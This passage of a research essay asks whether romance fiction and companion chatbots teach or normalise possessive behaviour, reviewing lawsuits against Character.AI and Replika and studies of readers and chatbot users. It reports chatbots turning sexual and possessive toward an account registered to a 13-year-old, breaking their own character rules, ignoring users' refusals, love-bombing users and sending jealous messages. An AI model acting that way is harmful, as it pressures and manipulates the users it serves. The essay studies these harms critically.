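The section on training data does not mention romance novels or fan fiction. Its main argument is "Garbage In, Garbage Out," that a model trained on harmful text will produce harmful text. The experiments on stories show that a model's output also depends on many other factors, including the form of the text, later training and the prompt.

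The most relevant test used a character named Beth Dutton, after a character in the television drama *Yellowstone*. Her definition specified that she "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone," but she kissed the tester after a few exchanges. This is unusually clear evidence of unrequested behavior, because the definition prohibited it. The complaint attributes the behavior to sexual material in the training data.

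Beth's name is a more specific possible explanation. In the series, Beth Dutton is sexually outspoken and has a long love affair, so the model may have followed what it had learned about her instead of the new description. According to the complaint, a recognizable name can affect a character's replies. If so, fiction may have influenced the chatbot through one well-known character rather than through a general romance script.

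The model may also just have been bad at following prohibitions. At the tester's request, another test character told a story although her definition said she never would, and a third listed curse words despite instructions not to swear. In those cases, the model followed the user's request instead of the description. The plaintiff's tests took about two hours total, which is too short to show how often characters break their rules.

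In another test, the app recommended a character called "CEO" to an account registered as a 13-year-old's. The character's replies became sexual and possessive, although the tester wrote only 80 words while it wrote 4,135. Its name and behavior both fit the domineering chief executive of popular romance. But the complaint does not include the character's description, in which its creator may have asked for a possessive man.

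Garcia also had a legal reason to emphasize the model over the descriptions. Her lawyers argue that the chatbots' words are Character.AI's own content, which would make it harder for the company to blame its users. Descriptions do reach the model, as Kieserman and colleagues confirmed by asking a character his age. Both the model and the descriptions could matter, and the complaint does not measure how much each contributes.

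The allegation about users' chats has better support because it refers to the company's own account of its methods. Garcia (2025) testified to a US Senate committee that the company had collected "children's most private thoughts to further train their models." If Character.AI trained on such conversations without filtering them, a possessive reply to one user could have made similar replies to others more likely. The complaint does not identify any conversation that the company trained on or any later reply that resulted from it.

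The main American complaint about Replika, which Tech Justice Law Project filed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is also about design. According to Knox and colleagues, it describes "love bombing," in which companions overwhelm new users with declarations of love and need. A chatbot could make such declarations because it learned a script from fiction, or because the company instructed it to or trained it for engagement.

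Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. That inquiry concerns personal data, so it may reveal more about the use of users' chats in training than about the use of novels.

### Where the cases stand

In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free-speech group FIRE, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not confirm anything about Character.AI's training data.

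In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement avoids a trial, where lawyers might have publicly presented evidence about the training data. Kentucky's attorney general has filed a separate *Complaint* in state court against Character.AI's parent company and its founders. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI but not Replika's maker, to answer questions about their companion chatbots.

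Even a verdict for the plaintiff might not settle whether fiction caused the chatbot's abusive behavior. A jury could find the product dangerously designed because it lacked age checks or ignored users' refusals, without deciding where the model learned to write like a possessive lover.

### What a single case can prove

One reliable transcript is enough to prove that a behavior is possible. In Roose's transcript, a chatbot without a romantic character description declared its love and ignored repeated refusals, so this behavior can occur outside companion apps and without a user requesting such a partner.

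Individual transcripts, interviews and legal complaints cannot show how common abusive behavior is. If it occurred in one conversation in 100,000, a service with a million conversations a day would produce ten such conversations daily, and journalists would mostly hear about the strangest. These sources also cannot show why the behavior happened, which would require controlled comparisons on the same model.

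## Whether romance fiction changes what readers accept from partners

Critics argued about possessive heroes in romance fiction decades before chatbots could play them. Some worried that women who enjoy stories about controlling men might become more willing to tolerate a controlling partner. Studies of romance readers are the closest older evidence on whether abusive scripts harm the people who encounter them, which is the last step in how fiction might affect chatbot users.

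### What readers get from a cruel hero

In *Loving with a Vengeance* (1982), the critic Tania Modleski asked why women enjoyed Harlequin romances, short mass-market love stories whose heroes were often cold and contemptuous. She argued that a reader who knows the hero will eventually propose can take each insult as a sign that he is already in love and fighting it. She also saw a revenge fantasy in the novels, since the reader knows that the man humiliating the heroine will end up in love with her. Modleski based these claims on the novels and did not interview their readers.

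The American scholar Janice Radway interviewed romance readers for *Reading the Romance* (1984). They were customers of Dorothy "Dot" Evans, a bookseller in a city Radway called Smithton. According to Knowt's *Women Read the Romance*, a set of study notes on one of Radway's articles, the research included sixty hours of interviews in 1980 and 1981, long conversations with sixteen regular customers, and a questionnaire that 42 women answered. Radway also analyzed the novels they loved and compared them with ones they disliked.

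When Radway asked the women what romances did for them, they talked less about the plots than about the act of reading, which got them away from housework and other people's demands. "My body is in the room but the rest of me is not," Evans said. Some husbands resented the reading, and some women hid the books they bought.

Radway drew her explanation of the cruel hero from the Smithton women's favorite novels. *Confluent Love and the Evolution of Ideal Intimacy* (2022), which partly repeats her study, summarizes the explanation. At first the hero seems like any other strong, aggressive man, but the heroine's love turns him into someone who can care for her. Readers can then reinterpret his earlier "reserve, indifference, and even cruelty" as a mask that protected a tender man. In one scene of the women's favorite book, Kathleen Woodiwiss's *The Flame and the Flower*, the hero forces sex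 on the heroine while she fights him.

A reader who applied this interpretation to her own husband might wait for hidden tenderness that was not there. Radway did not test whether any of the women did so. According to Flexpub's description of her book, she concluded that women read romances to protest against a narrow role and escape from it for a while, but that the books make the role look desirable.

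The Smithton group was small, its members had similar backgrounds, and Evans advised them on what to buy, so their shared tastes may partly have been hers. But they had not formed those tastes as a club. Matthews (2014) points out in *Studying the Romance Reader, Then and Now* that few of them knew each other until Radway brought them together.

Radway thought the women she studied wanted these stories because they looked after everyone else and nobody looked after them. The partial repeat of her study casts some doubt on this. In 2016, a researcher surveyed 65 women at a romance convention in San Francisco, interviewed 12 of them and coded 42 of their favorite novels. About two-thirds of the women worked full time, compared with about a fifth of Radway's readers. Eight of the ten interviewees with partners described them as supportive and emotionally available.

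The heroine makes the hero more emotional in at least 30 of the 42 novels, although these women should have had less need for a story about a cold man who learns to care. *Confluent Love and the Evolution of Ideal Intimacy* suggests that a familiar plot lets readers become absorbed in a story without examining its rules. If so, a woman's favorite hero may reveal little about the man she has or wants. But people who attend conventions are unusually devoted readers, and the women were not asked directly how they behaved in their own relationships.

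### The case that fantasy is not endorsement

Defenders of dark romance say readers know the difference between a thrilling hero and a good husband. Döring (2025) makes this case to teachers and youth workers in *Dark-Romance-Bücher zwischen Leselust und Moralpanik* ("Dark Romance Books Between the Pleasure of Reading and Moral Panic"). She agrees that "you belong to me now" would be a sign of a toxic relationship if a man said it in real life. In the novels, she argues, the same words are often also a promise that the hero belongs only to the heroine and that nobody will hurt her.

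Döring also disputes the common charge that the genre glorifies violence. She writes that the books usually name sexual violence as violence and condemn it, and that revenge on rapists and traffickers is central to several of the best-known ones. Most girls and women have experienced some form of harassment or assault, and she asks why they would enjoy books that celebrated violence. In her view, exaggerated stories full of guns, knives and corpses give them a way to put violent thoughts and experiences into words.

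Döring answers her question by interpreting the novels, but readers can enjoy a story for reasons other than those a scholar finds in it. She notes that *Haunting Adeline*, the stalker romance, has more than 500,000 positive ratings on the book site Goodreads. Those ratings show that people like the book, but they aren't evidence of what readers would accept from a partner.

Another common defense compares romance with crime fiction, whose readers rarely approve of murder. The comparison is imperfect because crime novels usually punish the murderer, while a romance rewards the possessive man with love. According to the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, people are more likely to adopt behavior they see rewarded. The story also rewards the heroine for staying with the possessive man, so if the theory applies to romance, a reader who identifies with her would be at more risk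 of tolerating control than of practicing it.

### Four different outcomes

Much of the dispute comes from treating four outcomes as one. Each needs its own evidence.

| Outcome | A reader it would describe | Evidence linking it to romantic fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying a trope | She likes stories in which a man follows the heroine home | Strong: sales, ratings and interviews |
| Believing it is realistic | She thinks that a man who won't give up must really be in love | Some, mainly from an experiment with films |
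| Tolerating it in a partner | She would stay with a man who told her whom she could meet | Almost none |
| Suffering or committing abuse | A partner has threatened her, or she has threatened a partner | Correlations that don't show which came first |

A woman could love stalker romances, find them absurd, and still leave a man who checked her phone. She could also be abused without having tolerated it, because abuse depends on what her partner does and whether she can safely leave. A higher rate of abuse among readers would therefore be poor evidence that the books had changed what they accept from partners.

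### Abuse and readers of *Fifty Shades*

The best-known survey of this kind is *Fiction or not?* (2014), by Amy Bonomi's team, which had earlier compared *Fifty Shades of Grey* with a checklist of abuse. The team analyzed answers from 655 women aged 18 to 24 at a large university in the American Midwest. Of these, 219 had read at least the first novel and 436 had read none of the series.

Women who had read at least the first novel but not all three were 1.25 times as likely as nonreaders to have had a partner who shouted or swore at them, and 1.34 times as likely to have had one who sent unwanted calls or texts. They were also about 1.8 times as likely to have fasted or used diet aids. These figures are adjusted for age and race.

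For the 122 women who had finished the trilogy, the study's summary of results lists links with binge drinking, using diet aids and having had five or more sexual partners, but not with abuse. If reading the series led to abuse, these women should have had the highest rates. One possible explanation for the missing link is that some women who had known a frightening partner found the story unpleasant and stopped reading.

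Timing is a bigger problem. The researchers asked about abuse at any point in a woman's life, and the first novel came out in 2011, so some of the partners had probably shouted at the women before the book existed.

A link this size could arise entirely from which women choose the book. Suppose that 30 percent of women have had a partner who pestered them with calls and texts, and that 40 percent of them read the novel, compared with 30 percent of other women. Then about 36 percent of readers and 27 percent of nonreaders would have had such a partner. Readers would be 1.35 times as likely to report one, even though reading had no effect. These percentages are invented, but the ratio is close to the figure of 1.34 for unwanted calls and texts.

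Women who have suffered abuse may choose dark romances because they recognize something in them or want a version of the story that ends safely. Western Independent's *Under the covers* (2024), an Australian article, describes Mrs Turner, who turned to increasingly dark romances after a sexual assault and said they gave her "power back sexually." In a survey, she would count as a dark romance reader with a history of abuse, although the assault happened before she turned to these books.

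Her account also shows an influence in the other direction. After reading scenes in which characters enjoyed choking, she talked about it with her husband and they slowly introduced it. The novels changed what she accepted from a partner, but she and her husband discussed the change and agreed to it. An abusive script treats such agreement as unnecessary. One reader's memory cannot show how often either kind of change happens.

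Bonomi's team acknowledged that a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether the reading or the abuse came first. They argued that the order might not matter much, because a novel could also reinforce the effects of earlier abuse. But the order matters a great deal for deciding whether the fiction causes abuse or attracts people who have already experienced it. Having more partners could also explain some of the link, since each new relationship is another chance of meeting an abusive person.

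In the same sample, women who had read *Fifty Shades* scored higher on hostile sexism, which is resentment of women, and on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection. Women who considered the story romantic also scored higher on benevolent sexism. The possessive hero presents control as protection, so the story may have encouraged this belief, but women who already held it may have liked him more.

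Neither result necessarily applies to dark romance. Döring excludes *Fifty Shades* from the genre because its couple negotiate a consensual sexual relationship and draw up a contract. Bonomi's team considered the same relationship abusive almost throughout. Researchers who disagree about whether the relationship is abusive will also disagree about what a survey of the novel's readers shows.

### Newer surveys of romance readers

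Shoemaker's master's thesis, *Reading Romance Fiction* (2026), reports more detailed surveys of romance reading in general. She surveyed two groups of undergraduate women in Toronto, 568 in the first survey and 601 in the second, with an average age of about 20. She asked how often they read romance, for how many years they had read it and at what age they started, whereas earlier studies had often just divided people into readers and nonreaders. In the first survey, she also asked which romance authors they recognized.

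Most of the correlations she found were weak, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Women who read romance more often had lower sexual self-esteem, or confidence in themselves as sexual partners (a correlation of about −0.2 in both surveys). Reading frequency would account for about 4 percent of the differences in their sexual self-esteem. Women who had been reading romance for longer believed slightly more strongly that couples can improve their sex lives through effort.

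In the first survey, 258 women (45 percent) said they read and enjoyed dark romance. Among them, those who read romance more often believed less strongly that effort improves a couple's sex life (a correlation of −0.16). They also had lower sexual self-esteem (−0.18), but this correlation was almost the same in the whole sample, so it is not evidence of anything specific to dark romance. Shoemaker advises caution about the subgenre results because the estimates are imprecise.

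The question about reading frequency covered all romance, so a woman who read dark romance once a year and gentle romance every day would count as a frequent reader. The thesis is useful evidence about young women who like dark romance, but it cannot show whether they tolerate possessive partners, because Shoemaker did not ask about jealousy, control or abuse.

The second survey offers some evidence that readers keep fiction separate from life. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women rated the realism of sex scenes in romance novels at an average of 3.3, below the midpoint. As a reason for reading, they rated entertainment (5.8) well above learning about themselves and others (4.0). But a reader who finds the sex unrealistic might still find the jealousy believable, and the averages don't rule out a minority who take the books as a guide.

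Readers' own accounts are more favorable than the correlations. In a 2009 study by Gretchen Anderton that Shoemaker reviews, over 75 percent of participants said reading romance had improved their sex lives. But many participants belonged to online romance communities, which people who found the books upsetting or harmful are unlikely to join.

### Experiments with novels

An experiment can avoid the problem of readers choosing their own books, because the researcher decides who reads what. Amanda Diekman, Mary McDonald and Wendi Gardner ran one on condom use in 2000. They thought romance novels taught a script in which passion sweeps people away and nobody stops to use a condom. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2010), a blog post about the study with further details in its comments, reports that the team examined 78 contemporary romances published from 1981 to 1996 and that only nine, or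 11.5 percent, portrayed condom use.

In a survey, frequent romance readers had more negative attitudes toward condoms, had used them less and were less inclined to use them in future. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read different texts once a week for three weeks. Afterward, those whose romance excerpts included condoms had more positive attitudes toward them than those who read ordinary romance excerpts. The study's summary, quoted on the romance scholars' blog Teach Me Tonight (2010), also reports a greater intention to use condoms. The blog cites the study as evidence that novels can influence real attitudes and behavior.

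The experiment shows that changing a detail of a love scene in romance fiction can affect what readers think of the same act in their own sex lives. But it compared two versions of romance, so it does not show that ordinary romance made anyone's attitudes worse. It also measured attitudes and intentions, which may differ from what participants did afterward.

Possessiveness is harder to change in a story than condom use, because a hero's jealousy often drives the plot. To test readers' tolerance directly, researchers could still write two versions of one scene, one in which the hero stops when the heroine says no and another in which he continues and she is glad. Some weeks later, they could ask readers how they would respond to specific behavior from their own partners, such as turning up uninvited after a refusal.

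*Fifty Shades Flipped* (Harris, Thai and Barlow, 2017) examined responses to a character closer to the domineering hero of romance fiction. In the study, 241 men and 240 women read an erotic story with a dominant man, one with a dominant woman, one without dominance, or a story that was not erotic. After the story about the dominant man, women reported more benevolent sexism than men did, and men agreed more than women with myths about rape.

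These are differences between women and men who read the same story. A difference between women who read it and women who read another story would be clearer evidence of its effect. The study also used only one short text, and general opinions about women are not a direct measure of what a reader would accept from a partner.

### An experiment with films about pursuit

The most relevant experiment on romantic persistence used films. Julia Lippman, a researcher at the University of Michigan, showed 426 female undergraduates a half-hour edit of one of six films, according to The Mary Sue's *Study Shows Some Romantic Comedies May Perpetuate Stalking Myths*. She then asked how much they agreed with myths about stalking, such as the claim that many victims were only playing hard to get.

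| Type of film | Titles | Agreement with stalking myths |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic comedy about a persistent man | *There's Something About Mary*, *Management* | Higher only in viewers who found the film realistic or became absorbed in it |
| Thriller about a frightening pursuer | *Sleeping with the Enemy*, *Enough* | Lower |
| Nature documentary | *March of the Penguins*, *Winged Migration* | Used for comparison |

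News reports often made the effect sound more general than Lippman did. Refinery29 (2016), for instance, told readers that romantic comedies "may actually convince you that stalking is super romantic." In her own article about the study, carried by Gant News, Lippman wrote that the comedies had this effect only on people who failed to keep a critical distance. She repeated this in an interview, NNEDV's *Rom-Com Buzzkills* (2020), and added that people who treat such films as guides often have little experience of relationships.

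Even the limited effect could have another explanation. Lippman randomly assigned the films but could not assign how realistic each woman found hers. A woman who already believes that persistence wins women over will probably find *There's Something About Mary* more realistic than other viewers do, but she has no reason to find a penguin documentary more realistic. Belief in the myths and perceived realism would then be correlated among viewers of the comedies even if the films had changed nobody's mind. Measuring the beliefs before and after the film would help separate the two explanations. The thriller result does not have this weakness.

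The questions also concerned stalking in general. The Durango Herald quotes Lippman's conclusion that such films can lead people to see stalking as a less serious crime, which could affect how they treat a friend who reports it. A woman could accept such a myth about other people's suitors but still call the police if someone stalked her. Lippman notes in her article that people who agree more with the myths are also more likely to say they have pursued someone who was not interested. This correlation links the myths to committing abuse but does not show that they cause it, because a persistent suitor has an obvious reason to believe that persistence is romantic.

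A romance novel might have a larger effect than a half-hour film because it takes many hours to read and often includes the hero's thoughts, which can make his pursuit seem sincere. But a reader who bought a book labeled "dark romance" has more warning than a student who watched a film chosen by a researcher. Hefner and Wilson (2013) also studied romantic comedies in *From Love at First Sight to Soul Mate*. According to Shoemaker, they found that people who watched them to learn about relationships held more romantic ideals. On average, Shoemaker's readers rated entertainment well above learning as a reason to read, which might protect them somewhat.

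Dark romance also combines features that appeared in separate films in Lippman's study. Its hero frightens the heroine, like the husband in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, and then wins her, like the suitor in a comedy. The fear might make readers take stalking more seriously, but the happy ending might do the opposite. It is unclear from Lippman's results which effect would be stronger.

### Why a model's case is different

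A romance reader has information that is not in the scene. She chose the book, knows its genre, expects the ending and can compare the hero with men she has met. She can enjoy his jealousy in the story without accepting it from a partner.

Training a model to predict the next word does not require it to distinguish how a romance hero behaves from how a partner should behave. If a character says "You're mine" after a refusal, training makes those words more likely in that context, whether the passage comes from a novel or a victim's statement to the police. Recognizing fiction does help the model predict text, because a novel and a police statement usually continue differently. But it can learn to predict these differences without learning that a partner should not behave like the hero.

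Döring could therefore be completely right about readers, and that would still offer little reassurance about chatbots. Proof that dark romance had lowered its readers' standards would also not show that a model had learned to act like its heroes. In *Story Imprinting*, a habit from short stories carried over into GPT-4.1's ordinary conversations, which were not presented as fiction.

Safety training can teach a model to treat fiction and conversation differently, but asking the model for its opinion is a poor test of whether it does. The model might correctly tell a user that demanding to read a partner's messages is controlling, then demand to read her messages while playing her boyfriend.

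## Reading about a possessive partner and talking to one

Suppose in a novel, Nina is putting on her coat for a party when her lover, Luca, blocks the doorway. "You're not going out like that," he says. "Who else will be there?" She hears the fear beneath his anger and hangs the coat back up. Now suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she is going to a party on Friday, and it replies with the same two sentences.

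Luca's lines are identical in both versions, but six things around them have changed.

| | In the novel | In the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Person he speaks to | Nina | The user, about her own evening |
| Person who answers | Nina, in the author's words | The user |
| Control of the plot | The author | The user and the model, within the company's limits |
| Promise about the ending | He and Nina will be happy | None |
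| Warning beforehand | Often a label, a blurb or tags | Sometimes a character description |
| Reach into the day | The book stays shut until she opens it | The app can send notifications |

Defenders of dark romance rely on most of the features in the novel's column when they argue that readers can enjoy a cruel hero safely. A chat offers few of these protections. Researchers have tested some of the differences separately, mostly with stories that don't involve jealousy.

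### Being addressed as "you"

Readers seem to process "you" differently from "he" or "she." In *When You and I Share Perspectives* (2009), Tad Brunyé, Tali Ditman and colleagues had people read short sentences about simple actions. *Pronouns and Visual Perspective-Taking*, a later paper from the same laboratory, gives peeling a cucumber as an example. Participants then saw a picture and decided whether it showed the action. Some pictures showed the action through the eyes of the person doing it, and others from an onlooker's viewpoint.

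After reading "you" or "I," people were quicker to recognize the view through the actor's eyes, while after "he" they were quicker to recognize the outside view. When the second experiment added some background about the character, only "you" still led readers to take the actor's view. The psychology blog OnFiction (2008) points out that a novel's first-person narrator may therefore not lead readers to see events through that narrator's eyes.

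Much contemporary romance has first-person narrators, while a companion calls its user "you," so the user may be more inside the scene than the reader. But Brunyé's team measured how fast people recognized a picture, not their feelings or beliefs. In their sentences, "you" was also the person acting, whereas in a possessive scene the companion mostly acts on the user. Hartung, Hagoort and Willems add that readers apparently don't need to simulate a character's perspective to understand a text.

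Child, Oakhill and Garnham (2020), in *Tracking your emotions*, measured readers' feelings and recorded the eye movements of 42 students reading 32 texts that averaged 71 words. Half the texts described something pleasant and half something unpleasant, and each had a "you" version and a "he or she" version. The pleasant texts made readers happier when they used "you." The pronoun made little difference to how readers felt about the unpleasant texts, which is evidence against assuming that direct address makes a frightening scene more upsetting. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to take on a negative emotion as their own.

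The advantage of "you" also faded within each text. At first, readers spent less time looking at "you" than at "he" or "she," but by the end they spent more. Child and colleagues think the details of the story increasingly clashed with what readers knew about their own lives. One text described the reader carrying home a heavy bag after finding a bargain, which a student sitting in a laboratory knew was false. The advantage may not fade this way when a companion chatbot says "you," because the user herself supplied the details about the party, the friends and the dress.

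Virtual reality experiments come closer to the subject. Gonzalez-Liencres, Zapata and colleagues (2020), in *Being the Victim of Intimate Partner Violence in Virtual Reality*, compared first-person and third-person views of partner abuse. *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence*, a review of this field, explains that experiencing a scene from inside a virtual body produces physical reactions and sensations similar to those in real life. Watching it as an outsider does not produce them to the same degree. The illusion of being inside the virtual body requires that body to move, or appear to feel touch, in time with the participant's own, and a text message has no equivalent.

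The review also reports that embodiment in such scenes can improve empathy in men who have abused their partners. Being abused in a simulation can therefore make people less tolerant of abuse. A companion that presents its orders as love might not have this effect, since the user has less reason to recognize them as abuse.

### Having to answer

A reader can't stop Nina from hanging up her coat, but a chatbot user has to reply, change the subject or close the app, which makes the user partly responsible for what happens next.

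Dillman Carpentier, Rogers and Barnard studied this kind of control in experiments with simple online stories. People who could make choices for a character felt more connected to that character. This connection made them more likely to take part in a charitable act that fitted the character, even though they had not practiced charity in the story. The result held for happy and unhappy endings and for stories told in the first, second or third person.

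Letting readers make choices for a character does not always change how a story affects them. *How to help your depressed friend?* (2022) reports two experiments with a story about depression, which people either read straight through or steered by choosing for the main character. In the first, with 216 participants, the choices had no effect on learning or on identification with the character. For the second, with 155 participants, the researchers made the choices more meaningful and built the lessons into the story better. Making choices then led people to reconsider their own outlook more, apparently because they identified more with the character, but it did not improve their factual learning.

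A companion chat resembles the second version more than the first, since a user can write anything and the next reply will usually respond to it. But the user controls only the character who receives the orders. If the results of these experiments apply, she should become more like the character she writes for herself, not more like Luca. She gets practice in placating a jealous man if her character keeps apologizing and staying home, and in refusing him if she writes "I'm going anyway."

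Older research on role-play suggests that acting out a scene can affect people more than hearing it. In 1965, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann studied 26 young women who smoked. Some acted the part of a patient whose doctor tells her she has lung cancer, and the others listened to a recording of one of these sessions. Two weeks later, the women who had acted the part reported a much larger drop in their smoking. The sample was small, however. The scene also gave the women a true and frightening reason to smoke less, which many smokers already want to do, while a companion's orders give a user no comparable reason to obey.

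Conversation can also be more persuasive than reading. In a large British study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with an AI model changed people's political opinions roughly 40 to 50 percent more than reading a short message it had written. The models were instructed to persuade, and they were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information. A jealous companion offers few facts, so its influence would have to come from affection, guilt or repetition, which the study was not designed to measure.

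Control over a story may also make people feel responsible for it. *Interactive Narratives*, a 2014 review that proposes a theory of how such stories work, lists responsibility among the feelings that user control might change. When Luca loses his temper, a reader can blame him or the author, but a user whose companion turns hostile can scroll up and see the message she sent just before. She may conclude that she provoked it, which is what many abusers tell their partners.

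### Endings, warnings and notifications

Romance video games fall between the novel and the chatbot. In the type called otome games, the player usually controls a heroine with several male love interests. She makes choices and the characters speak to her, but professional writers wrote their lines in advance. If a hero is possessive, the writers decided how far he would go and how his story would end.

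In *He will always love me*, Zhao and Bowman (2026) analyzed written answers from 293 Chinese players about their relationships with these characters. They found six themes, including authentic romance, companionship and integration into daily life. So a fictional partner can become part of someone's daily life without a language model.

There is less evidence about how the games affect players' standards. *The impact of game character identification on otome game players' mate selection* (Pei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether identifying with a character influences what players look for in a partner. This is closer to the question than enjoyment is, but the qualities a woman wants in a partner may not show what she would tolerate from a man she already loves. A game about a devoted hero could lead her to expect more attention and also make her less wary of jealousy.

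A novelist who writes Luca's order can already know how he will make up for it, but a chatbot has no finished plot. The model may write an apology in its next reply, a month later, or never. Dark romances also often introduce a more dangerous man from whom the hero can rescue the heroine, but nothing requires the model to do this. The user can write these scenes herself, but then she has to redeem Luca herself.

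A reader who finishes a romance gets the happy ending she expected, but a user can lose a chatbot partner for a reason unrelated to the story, such as a company replacing its software. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which sorted posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that coping with model updates and loss was one of six main themes.

A dark romance also usually advertises its contents, but a Character.AI user who sees only a charming greeting may not know that she has chosen a chatbot that plays a possessive man. None of the experiments on pronouns or choices varied whether people were warned, so they don't show how much a warning protects people.

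There is even less research on notifications. The best example is still the woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews whose companion sent her jealous messages while she was visiting her boyfriend. A reader can think about a novel all day, but it doesn't send her messages asking who she is with. To measure the effect of such messages, a company could turn them off for a random group of users and compare how anxious that group and other users felt about going out.

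### Treating the chat as fan fiction

Many users see a companion chatbot as a story they are writing. Researchers at NYU Tandon describe people acting out romantic fantasies and building fictional worlds with Character.AI. This is the main reason to expect that chatbots do no more harm than novels. If a woman knows that Luca is a character she is helping to write, his orders should affect her no more than they would in a novel.

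A survey of 92 people with chatbot partners complicates this argument. In *Understanding Human-Chatbot Romance*, Ebner and Szczuka (2025) tested what predicted the intensity of these relationships. Romantic fantasy was the strongest predictor. Seeing the chatbot as humanlike and having an avoidant attachment style, which usually means discomfort with closeness, were also predictors. Loneliness, the usual explanation for such relationships, did not significantly predict intensity.

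The researchers also interviewed 15 people about how they used fantasy. According to RC Trust's *Falling for code was not the plan* (2026), an article from their research center, participants imagined everyday situations, future meetings and more human versions of their partners. Some did so to make up for the technology's limits, and some described painful moments when they realized the relationship could not exist in the physical world. Ebner had asked participants for screenshots showing that their relationship was romantic and long-term, to exclude bots and people who had invented one.

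Among these users, those who fantasized more tended to have more intense relationships with their companions. The survey cannot show which came first, since a person who is already in love has more reason to daydream. Intensity is also not the same as harm, and none of the predictors concerns a companion's jealousy or control. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that users are safe just because they are fantasizing, an assumption behind the common defense that dark romance is only fantasy.

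In *‘You Cannot Expect Such Validation in Real Life’*, Depounti and Saukko (2025) directly compare companion chatbots with romance novels. They interviewed 20 mostly midlife women who used Replika. Many of the women's fantasies were about an attentive partner, much like those that earlier researchers had found among romance readers, and some of the women had inattentive husbands. The new finding was that the women also used the chatbot to manage their emotions, for instance by having it confirm their worth. A woman who relies on a companion for this may take its insults harder than a reader takes a hero's insults to a heroine, though the interviews did not test this.

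### The woman who asked for a possessive boyfriend

The best-known account of a user asking a chatbot to be a possessive partner is *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025), a *New York Times* article about a 28-year-old nursing student who goes by Ayrin. She instructed ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and to be "dominant, possessive and protective." She had never used a chatbot before, but she had taken part in online fan fiction communities, and the chats felt similar to her, except that she was building her own world with a machine instead of adding to an existing one with strangers.

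Ayrin said her relationship with the chatbot, which had named itself Leo, began as "a fun experiment" and turned into an attachment. She was spending more than 20 hours a week with it, and one week she spent 56. Her husband, who lived in another country, compared one of her erotic scenes with Leo to *Fifty Shades* and was not bothered by it. Ayrin said she did not believe Leo was real, but "the effects that he has on my life are real."

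One of those effects was real jealousy. At Ayrin's request, Leo pretended to date other women and told her about them. She became jealous when he described kissing a woman called Amanda on a hike, and over time the stories hurt her. When she told Leo this, he replied that the fantasy was not healthy for her and suggested that they be exclusive, and she agreed.

This shows that a person can write the premise of a scene, know that it is fiction and still be hurt by it. The user also found out what she disliked and got the story changed. Novels can hurt readers too, but a character like Mr. Rochester cannot reply to a reader he has upset.

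Ayrin had asked for a possessive man, but Hill does not report Leo giving her any orders about clothes or friends. When a coworker showed her pornography at work, Leo told her that her comfort and well-being were his top priorities. The word "possessive" seems to have had a milder effect here than on the Character.AI companion that held its user captive. The models and the rest of the instructions also differed, so it is impossible to tell from these two cases why the effects were different. Ayrin also chose which conversations to share.

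ChatGPT could keep track of only about 30,000 words of conversation with Leo, so after a week or so Ayrin had to start again with a version that had forgotten the details. She cried with friends each time, as if after a breakup, and by January 2025 she was on version 20. She began paying $200 a month, partly because she hoped to keep one version forever. A test for abusive language would not detect her distress, because it came from losing a kind partner.

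### Which partner has the power

Some researchers argue that companions reverse the usual roles. For her master's thesis, *Me, My AI Boyfriend, and I*, Reilama (2024) built relationships with two companions and conducted seventeen interviews with AI characters on five services. She concludes that the user takes the dominant role and the companion the submissive one, whatever its gender. The user creates the companion, shapes it to her wishes and can delete it, a power she calls almost godlike.

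Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, also emphasize the user's control. They analyzed 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments on the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu and interviewed 23 people, 12 of whom had AI partners. They compared these partners with human ones and with characters in romance games. Users' wishes and sense of self dominated the AI relationships, but the user's messages and the AI's replies continually shaped each other.

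On this view, the user of a companion chatbot is safer than a romance reader or a woman with a possessive boyfriend. She can delete Luca's order and ask for another reply, rewrite his description or leave, and he cannot follow her down the street. The greater danger might be that she gets used to a partner who never has needs of his own. Reilama shares this worry and thinks the possibility of addiction complicates the user's power. But her evidence comes mainly from characters she created herself, and a user who picks a mafia boss created by a stranger starts with less control.

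One experiment gives this view some support. For her master's thesis, *From Human Love to Artificial Intimacy*, Shih (2026) had people talk every day for a week with an AI romantic partner that had one of four styles of handling conflict. On the last day, the partner started a scripted conflict. Participants partly kept the habits they had in arguments with people, but put slightly less constructive effort into resolving this one. Shih calls this "script dilution," meaning that people use the same strategies but with less intensity.

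In interviews, participants often attributed the partner's hurtful replies to technical limitations, since it was "just AI." Someone who reads "You're not going out like that" as a software error is unlikely to obey it. But these participants had talked to their partners for only a week, and the researcher had assigned the partner's style. A user who has spent months with a character she loves may find it harder to dismiss what he says. The quarrel was also an ordinary conflict that did not involve sustained surveillance or threats.

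Most reasons to think chat is safer depend on the user's controls working. If Luca stops when she tells him to, she has more power than a reader, but if he apologizes and starts again, as one companion did in Chen and Hiniker's interviews, she has less, because a reader can at least skip ahead to the apology after which he changes. Some Replika reviewers reported that settings, downvotes and commands did nothing, which left them little control beyond deleting the app.

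The case that companion chatbots do more harm than novels is strongest when the chatbot brings up the user's real plans, ignores her objections and has become something she relies on, and weakest when she has built a scene for fun and can change it. Both could happen on the same app, so a single verdict on whether chatbots are worse than novels would leave out the most important difference.

### What a user has agreed to

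Someone who consents to a fictional scene has not necessarily consented to everything that type of character might do. A woman who asks a chatbot to play a possessive mafia boss has agreed to hear "You're mine" in his imaginary mansion, but she has not obviously agreed to messages about her actual boyfriend or to sulking when she says she has to study. Even "You're mine" can be intrusive the next morning, when the scene is over.

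| How the possessive line arrived | What the user agreed to |
|---|---|
| She wrote the character and asked for jealousy | Jealousy within the story she described |
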